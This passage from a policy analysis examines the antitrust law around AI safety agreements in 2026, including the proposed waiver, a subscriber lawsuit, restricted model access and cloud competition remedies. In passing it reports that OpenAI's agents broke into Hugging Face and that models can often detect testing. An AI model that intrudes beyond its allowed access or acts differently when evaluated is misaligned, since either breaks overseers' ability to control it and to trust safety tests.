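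The European car-emissions case shows how such an agreement can break the law. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, and they agreed not to clean it better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks that hold exhaust-cleaning fluid.

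A joint safety standard should therefore set a minimum and let every firm exceed it. Otherwise the firms may be accused of quality-fixing, or agreeing not to improve their products. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, raised this possibility in remarks reported by Clubic. The carmakers' customers and neighbours would have gained from competition on clean exhaust. Competition on AI capability may instead put the public at greater risk, but a regulator would start with the same question of whether rivals had agreed to hold back a technology.

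A minimum standard can still delay releases, and whether the delay is ancillary depends on the agreement's main purpose. If developers run a joint programme to find and fix dangerous abilities, and each promises not to release a model until it has been through the programme, the delay serves the programme. But if they agree to a delay and then promise to use it for safety work, the delay is the main purpose. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position in 2026 by calling for a slowdown instead of joint safety protocols that would slow releases as a side effect.

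David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, has made the best case for a joint limit on training or release dates. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. Suppose a joint delay loses customers 5% of one year's output but cuts from 10% to 5% the chance of an accident that would halt the industry for two years. The expected loss from the accident falls from 20% of a year's output to 10%, so the agreement saves customers twice as much output as they lose from the delay.

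The economics are sound, but the parties would have to prove those probabilities to a judge, and developers themselves disagree about them. The argument also fails if the court applies the per se rule, because the court won't hear the evidence. Holland & Knight advise that a court will view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from a joint investment in safety research in which each firm sets its own timetable.

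The harder problem, according to Felstead, is that a pause works only if firms commit to it, tell each other about failures, check compliance and punish cheating, and a plaintiff would use those same features to prove an illegal agreement. The models of repeated competition discussed earlier also depend on rivals seeing each other's progress, which is the information antitrust lawyers least want them to exchange. A vague understanding would be harder to attack in court, but no firm could rely on it.

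### The request for a waiver

The 2026 dispute began on 28 July, when 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models, including Dario Amodei, published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea, but only for "some point in the future" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

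On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The second of his three proposed steps was for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He called some of this coordination "legally challenging" and said it would need government support. He asked officials only to grant a "narrow waiver" so that rivals could discuss some safety questions; he didn't ask them to join the talks. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals that day.

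OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, then said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express. Lehane and Amodei may have had different agreements in mind. Rivals can already discuss threats and tests, and a waiver for conversations would not protect them if they then agreed to limit training. Amodei's waiver was therefore either unnecessary or too narrow for what he wanted to do.

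Smaller companies suspected a power grab. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies must not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called the request a pretext for a cartel. Political scientist Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was proposing to slow a race his own company was winning.

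Amodei said in an August argument with Sacks that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones (Fortune, 2026). An agreement among only the leaders to train more slowly would do that by giving Cohere time to catch up. Gomez's objection is much stronger against release conditions that the leaders write and everyone has to meet.

Four antitrust officials, two of them from the Biden administration, gave their views within about a week:

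- **Lina Khan, former FTC chair:** existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products, and "there's no AI exemption" from them.
- **Andrew Ferguson, FTC chair:** companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He said he was giving his personal opinion.
- **Jonathan Kanter, former head of the antitrust division:** AI firms don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption.
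- **Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official running the antitrust division:** the existing framework can accommodate safety work, and any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

Khan and Kanter's argument is persuasive for products that harm the people who buy them. It is weaker for products that endanger others, because buyers then give a firm little reason to be careful and the law on defective products acts only after the harm. Their position makes most sense alongside new safety legislation. One antitrust expert consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce in November took that view, preferring regulation in advance to any exemption.

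### A lawsuit over agreeing in public

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they rely on Amodei's essay, his rivals' replies and the July letter in which employees complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

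The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, but courts can infer one without a signed document. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had each received a letter inviting all of them to impose the same terms on cinemas, and who then did so. A court could treat an essay inviting rivals to slow down like that letter. But the replies to the essay named no dates or amounts, whereas the distributors had actually changed their terms. OpenAI had also paused training more than a month before the essay appeared, after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

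Subscribers also have to show that they were harmed. Another federal judge dismissed a consumer case against Google in the third quarter because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search engines would have been available without Google's conduct, according to the Legal 500. AI subscribers would similarly need evidence that better models would have reached them sooner.

An antitrust case can deter cooperation even if it fails. Suppose 30 million US subscribers each lost $2 a month in value for a year, or $720 million in total. If they won, the court would triple that to about $2.2 billion, and they could collect all of it from any one defendant. A government investigation could also last for years and require millions of pages of documents. Google could afford this, but a small, careful developer might refuse to join even a lawful agreement.

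### What the government has done since October

By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). This exemption went well beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had described in September. Neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have granted any exemption by early December.

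The Justice Department said in September that it was considering guidance on AI safety agreements, but it does not seem to have published any. Its antitrust division was still changing leaders. The previous head left in February, and President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to take over.

The wider guidelines on cooperation between competitors are also missing. The agencies issued them in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Ferguson said the withdrawal came from "spite and resentment" and left millions of businesses in the dark. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, a July commentary from aicentral, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and closed it to comments in May. They were still working on the update in July, and there has been no sign of it since.

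Restoring the old guidelines would do little for the leading developers. They offered a safety zone to collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, but not to agreements that were unlawful per se. ICLE, the law and economics centre, has proposed a 25% threshold for joint research. Menlo estimates that Anthropic alone receives 55% of what companies spend on access to models, so any joint project that included it would exceed both limits. To help these developers, the new guidelines would have to mention safety agreements specifically.

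Most antitrust experts seem to favor guidance from the agencies over an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel anonymously. The most common answer was to refuse an exemption but welcome guidance, including faster replies to firms that ask in advance whether a plan is lawful. One member objected that even a flexible reading of existing law would invite officials to trade competition against safety, which *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* arguably forbids. The Chamber is a business lobby and published only selected answers, so the panel is only a rough guide to professional opinion.

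Firms can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The process is often slow, but during the pandemic the department promised answers on medical projects within seven days. A favourable letter does not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, though a judge may find its reasoning persuasive.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to help manufacturers and distributors coordinate medical supplies. For an AI agreement under this act, the government would have to find a threat to national defence and supervise the meetings. Its involvement would partly answer Gomez's complaint about private rule-making. The voluntary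 White House accord of September offers much weaker protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials' tacit approval of a joint buying programme did not give oil companies antitrust immunity.

Felstead's preferred solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. A firm that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. Amodei moved in this direction on 30 November with an outline for legislation that would set a speed limit on using new models to build their successors and let the government block models that fail independent tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days for all developers, at least four times the 14 days that Anthropic has imposed on itself alone.

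According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes using the law to weaken companies' liability or to stop states from going further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a stricter bill that would ban superintelligent AI. A ban would raise no antitrust problem either, but it would also leave developers nothing to race for at the top of the market.

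### When safety limits who may use a model

Developers can also hurt competition in the name of safety by choosing who gets their strongest model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected partners access to Mythos to find security flaws in critical infrastructure while everyone else waited. According to aicentral, an April analysis on the competition-policy site ProMarket argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1 and that AI firms have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access.

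The legal risk depends on who made the decision. A company that decides alone to withhold a model makes no agreement, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply, and US law generally lets firms choose their customers. Glasswing involved agreements, but courts usually judge contracts between a supplier and its customers under the more lenient rule of reason. The risk would be greater if the partners helped decide whom to admit. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, had violated the Sherman Act by letting members make it hard for their local competitors to join.

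Protection and exclusion can look the same for the first few weeks, since both keep most customers out. Some details of the arrangement would help an outsider to tell them apart:

- **Admission.** Suppose two security companies protect similar customers and have equally good safeguards. If the developer admits one and rejects the other, the danger of the model can't be the reason.
- **The developer's own use.** A developer that thinks a model too dangerous to sell should be just as careful about building it into its own products.
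- **Duration.** A protective limit should end when defenders have had time to prepare, or when other models can do the same things.
- **Lighter alternatives.** If supervised access or a filter would prevent the same misuse, a complete refusal is harder to justify.

Mythos does fairly well on duration, since the limit lasted only about four months. Amodei also says Anthropic gave up a lead, which would be odd if the aim were to exclude rivals, though a shortage of chips may explain part of the wait. Admission is harder to judge without a list of the companies Anthropic turned down.

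The terms for sharing discoveries may be the best evidence of the partners' motives. A partner that wants safer infrastructure gains when everyone, including its competitors, fixes a flaw, while one that wants a commercial advantage would rather keep the flaw secret. If the contract requires partners to report flaws to the makers of the affected software, companies outside the group get much of the protection without using the model.

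## Which competition policies would keep the market open to cautious firms?

A developer that is slow by choice can survive if it can re-enter the market later. To do so, it needs to rent computing power on the same terms as its rivals, reach customers who have already chosen another supplier, and keep its researchers while its sales are weak. Competition authorities have tools to help with all three, but most of them would help a careless latecomer just as much.

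### Leaving a cloud provider

Competition authorities have done the most about concentration in the cloud market. After an investigation of almost two years, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition was "not working well" (*Cloud Services Market Investigation*, 2025). Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the UK market, and customers very rarely switched providers, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026). The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules of conduct on them.

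The CMA's board decided against this in March 2026. It accepted voluntary changes from both companies and opened an inquiry into Microsoft's business software instead. Kirkwood's *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026) reports a debate about whether that was enough. The CMA defends the voluntary route as faster in *Actions on cloud and business software* and says it can still return to its formal powers.

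The European Union has a similar law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts duties on "gatekeepers", the platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) proposes to make AWS and Microsoft's Azure gatekeepers, although they do not meet the law's numerical thresholds. Two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter expect a final decision within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. A separate EU law, the Data Act, already covers switching between cloud providers of any size.

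| Measure | What has happened | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| UK, cloud services | Voluntary changes by AWS and Microsoft since March 2026 | CMA update in spring 2027 |
| UK, Microsoft's business software | Proposed strategic market status, October 2026 | Final decision by 13 February 2027 |
| EU, AWS and Azure under the DMA | Preliminary view, 25 June 2026 | Final decision, then six months to comply |
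| EU, Data Act | Switching rules in force since September 2025 | Ban on switching fees from 12 January 2027 |

The voluntary route has produced faster results so far. According to the CMA, AWS and Microsoft had by October stopped charging customers to transfer their data when they switch providers. DMA duties on the two companies are very unlikely to apply before mid-2027, more than a year and a half after the Commission opened its inquiries.

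But exit fees matter little to an AI developer. Moving 10 million gigabytes of training data at five cents a gigabyte would cost $500,000, which is less than 1% of the price of a training run that costs hundreds of millions. Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue more broadly, in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, that ending the fees does no harm and little good, and that lawmakers should target the product bundles that keep customers in place. The Data Act also lets a provider charge for ending a fixed-term contract early, so it would not free a developer from commitments like Anthropic's.

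Technical barriers matter more, and the CMA is now examining them. It asked developers for evidence by 3 December on how they manage containers and access permissions across clouds, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). Permissions are especially important for AI agents because companies must decide which files and systems each agent may use. If those permissions work only inside one cloud, its customers will tend to choose agents sold there.

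Designating a cloud company as a gatekeeper under the DMA would bar it from using its business customers' private data to compete with them. This would help dependent developers, because a cloud company that hosts a rival's model can see a good deal of such data. Designation would not solve their bigger problem, a refusal to supply more chips, because the DMA's duty to offer fair access covers app stores, search engines and social networks but not clouds. CNA's sources expect extra conditions for AWS and Azure but gave no details. The third inquiry described in the European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) is examining whether the DMA suits cloud services at all.

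### Access to Microsoft's software

The UK inquiry into Microsoft may do more for independent developers than the cloud measures. Many large companies prefer AI products from suppliers they already use, and Microsoft can build its Copilot assistant into software that about 20 million people in the UK use each month. The CMA plans to examine whether other AI suppliers can compete with Copilot on equal terms. The proposed designation covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the CMA is not persuaded that AI will erode Microsoft's power within five years, according to The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026).

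If Microsoft had to give outside assistants the same access to email, calendars and documents as Copilot, a developer that released six months late could still offer a product that works on its first day. Without that access, the delay would also give Microsoft six more months to build Copilot into its customers' routines. The CMA thinks the market for such tools is open now but could close, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*. Consultation has ended, but the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets out no remedy, so any binding rule is still some way off.

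### Investors and hired teams

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The staff used legal powers to obtain the contracts and found that the cloud companies had gained shares of revenue, some consultation or control rights, and some exclusive rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change cloud provider, and could give investors sensitive technical and business information that others lack. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented from part of the report.

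A ban on cloud companies' investments in AI developers would probably hurt cautious firms. The $8 billion that Amazon committed in 2023 and 2024 helped Anthropic while its sales were still small, and a firm that plans to move slowly especially needs investors who will wait for returns. Narrower rules would preserve this funding while making developers less dependent on their investors. A competition authority could forbid exclusive supply, stop the investor's cloud staff from passing a developer's information to its model team, and limit how much of the investment the developer must spend on the investor's cloud.

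Hiring a developer's team and licensing its technology, as Microsoft did with Inflection, used to fall outside most merger rules because no company changed hands. In September 2024 the CMA decided that the Inflection deal was a merger it could review, because Microsoft had acquired a working team along with its know-how. The German authority reached a similar view but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but dropped the case after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not take on mergers that member states had no power to review themselves.

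The CMA cleared the Inflection deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. By the same reasoning, it would clear a deal for a cautious firm that had lost most of its customers. Merger law protects competition, so an authority would have no reason to object if the buyer dropped the firm's precautions. A review can also come too late, because researchers who want to leave a failing company will leave anyway. Stricter review would help most while the firm is still strong, by stopping a large supplier from removing a rival that could have recovered.

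### Portable memory and default placement

A late developer can win customers more easily if they can take their data with them. European privacy law already gives people the right to obtain, in a form that other software can read, the data they have provided to a service. That should cover the messages a person typed into a chatbot, but probably not the profile the chatbot has built from them, because European privacy regulators exclude conclusions that a company draws about a user. Losing the profile makes a new chatbot feel unfamiliar, so a useful rule would have to include it. A patient user can already transfer some of it by asking the old chatbot to write down what it remembers and pasting the result into the new one.

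For agents, the Model Context Protocol does a similar job. Anthropic created it and in December 2025 gave it to a new foundation that Anthropic and OpenAI helped to start within the Linux Foundation. No single developer can now change the standard to suit itself. But a law can't do much to help customers move the prompts and tests they have built around one model to another.

The US search case against Google has produced the most direct remedy for default placement. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He included Gemini because Google could have used the same tactics to dominate AI assistants. Google may still pay phone and browser makers to feature its products, but Mehta later limited default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026.

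Under the one-year limit, a developer that misses one round of contracts because it is still testing can compete in the next, instead of waiting several years. But the judge did not remove the advantage of having more money, and a small firm will rarely outbid Google.

Mehta also ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. User data probably gives AI developers only a modest lead in general capability, so forcing chatbot makers to pool their conversations would bring small gains and serious privacy risks. Access to a search index would help competitors more, because an assistant needs one to answer questions about recent events and building one is expensive.

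### Computing power and equal service

Governments can also supply computing power. The UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer has about 5,400 AI chips, and the EU plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 each. California's SB 53, which also requires safety frameworks, set up a group to design a public cluster called CalCompute and report by January 2027.

These projects would not support a frontier developer for long. Anthropic spent roughly $1 billion a month on computing for training, research and internal use in early 2026, so a public programme with $1 billion a year would cover about one month of that spending each year. The same money could still pay for a great deal of safety research, or for a newcomer that builds smaller models.

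Unlike the other remedies, public computing power lets the government choose who benefits. It could reserve chips for developers that accept outside testing, or lend them to a firm for the weeks it spends testing a finished model. This would subsidize caution directly, but officials would have to judge which firms are cautious, and firms would learn to claim whatever helped them qualify.

Besanson proposes duties on the developers that sell access to their models. They would have to:

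- serve outside applications as well as their own;
- disclose how their assistants choose between services;
- sell access on fair and non-discriminatory terms;
- explain who gets their restricted models and how access will widen.

The last duty would bind cautious firms in particular, since they are the most likely to restrict a model. Anthropic, for example, would have had to publish its criteria for admitting partners to Mythos. That would be a burden, but it would help answer critics who suspect that safety is a cover for favouritism. The duties will be less necessary if agent tools become properly portable.

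A similar rule for clouds would address the chip shortage more directly than the DMA does. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 new chips. Its own model team wants 60,000 and outside developers want 90,000. If the company serves itself first, the outside developers get 40,000. If it has to divide the chips in proportion to demand, they get 60,000. The rule would be hard to police because everyone would exaggerate their needs, and a company that has to share its chips may buy fewer of them. But for a cautious firm that rents from its rivals, the rule would still be more valuable than the right to leave a cloud for free.

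### How open entry can make development less safe

The drawback of most of these measures, including portable memory, shorter default contracts and fair access to chips, is that they would help a developer that did no testing as much as one that tested for six months. In several of the race models, extra rivals make everyone less careful.

Some of these measures add developers at the frontier, while others mainly reduce what a firm gains by being first. Gan's formula shows how the two effects compare. It calculates how much a month's delay must reduce risk before a lab acting alone will accept the delay, so a lower figure means a more careful lab. The table extends his main case to other numbers of labs, assuming the prize stays the same share of the industry's value.

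| Labs at the frontier | Head start as decisive as in Gan's main case | Head start half as decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Three | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| Four | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Five | 16.3% | 8.8% |

Going from three labs to four makes each lab less careful unless head starts also become more than a third less decisive. If head starts become half as decisive, the market is safer with four labs than it was with three, but not with five. The exact figures depend on Gan's rough starting assumptions, but the comparison suggests that portability and short default contracts are safer ways to open the market than subsidies for new frontier developers.

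### More competition

Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, warned in a 2023 newspaper essay that AI could lock in the dominance of the largest technology companies. She also thinks existing law can deal with dangerous products, so she wants authorities to lower barriers and prosecute harm. Hogg and Bulla argue similarly about cloud services. Korinek and Vipra add that if AI becomes able to do most work, a company that dominates it could gain enormous political power. Having several strong firms helps limit that power and gives customers somewhere to go when a supplier behaves badly.

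This position would be hard to defend if entrants were less careful than established firms, or if leaders cut their testing when a new rival appeared. There is some evidence of both. xAI, the most successful late entrant, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report and published one the following month. According to the Financial Times, testers had six months with GPT-4, when OpenAI was far ahead, and only days with some models by spring 2025. But Anthropic was also an entrant, and it published the first of the safety frameworks. The record so far is mixed, so it gives little reason to rely on entry alone.

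### A few closely regulated firms

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of Korinek and Vipra's paper, makes the best-known case for the opposite approach. Vipra and Korinek expected the market to settle on one or a few leading producers. They wanted regulators to keep it open to challengers, but also to treat the producers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on price, safety, reliability and equal access. They argued that concentration might even help safety, because a firm with few rivals bears more of the consequences of its own accidents and feels less pressure to release quickly. Dziuda's argument for supporting a limited number of developers also suggests that concentration might help safety, as does the time OpenAI gave its testers when it had a long lead.

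The forecast behind this position has held up poorly. When Vipra and Korinek circulated their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. The paper's 2024 version reproduces an estimate of each firm's share of spending on generative AI models, which lists Anthropic only among the "others". A regulator choosing which firms to treat as utilities in 2023 would probably have left out Anthropic, which now leads in business sales and has accepted some of the costliest delays.

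Limiting the number of firms could also start a race. If only three firms will get a licence, each has a reason to hurry, and a licence is worth more. The case for regulated giants would weaken further if firms with long leads proved no more careful than the rest. OpenAI was one of the two largest sellers of models when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so size and money did not prevent an accident, although OpenAI had a close rival at the time rather than a long lead. If AI starts to do most AI research and one firm pulls far ahead, the case for regulated giants will look much stronger, because there may then be only one or two firms left to regulate.

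### Open entry with binding safety floors

The third position is to let anyone enter the market but hold every developer of dangerous models to the same minimum standard. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 is a weak form of this, combining safety duties for the largest developers with a plan for public computing power that start-ups and researchers could use. The EU goes further, as the DMA and the Data Act lower barriers to entry while the AI Act sets duties for the most capable models. Amodei's November proposals for a speed limit and independent tests would set a stricter minimum standard, though he did not present them as competition policy.

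A safety floor that only requires safety staff, documents or a share of computing power would leave most of the danger in place, because in Gan's calculations a common limit on speed reduced the danger far more than extra safety spending did. A firm that enters a market with a common speed limit gains much less by cutting corners.

It would count against this position to find that the floor keeps out the entrants it was meant to admit, as privacy rules seem to have done to small app makers. It would also count against it if developers pass the tests and still cause serious accidents, which is a real possibility now that models can often detect testing, or if customers move to suppliers outside the law's reach, such as foreign firms and open-weight models.

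No government has yet tried open entry together with a strict safety floor, so the evidence for it is mostly theoretical. It still fits the facts better than the alternatives, because it doesn't require regulators to guess which firms will lead or entrants to be careful voluntarily. Until a floor exists, governments can safely pursue portability, short default contracts, access to Microsoft's software and limits on exclusive cloud deals, all of which mainly reduce the value of being first. Large subsidies for new frontier developers are better left until the floor is in place, or tied to outside testing from the start.
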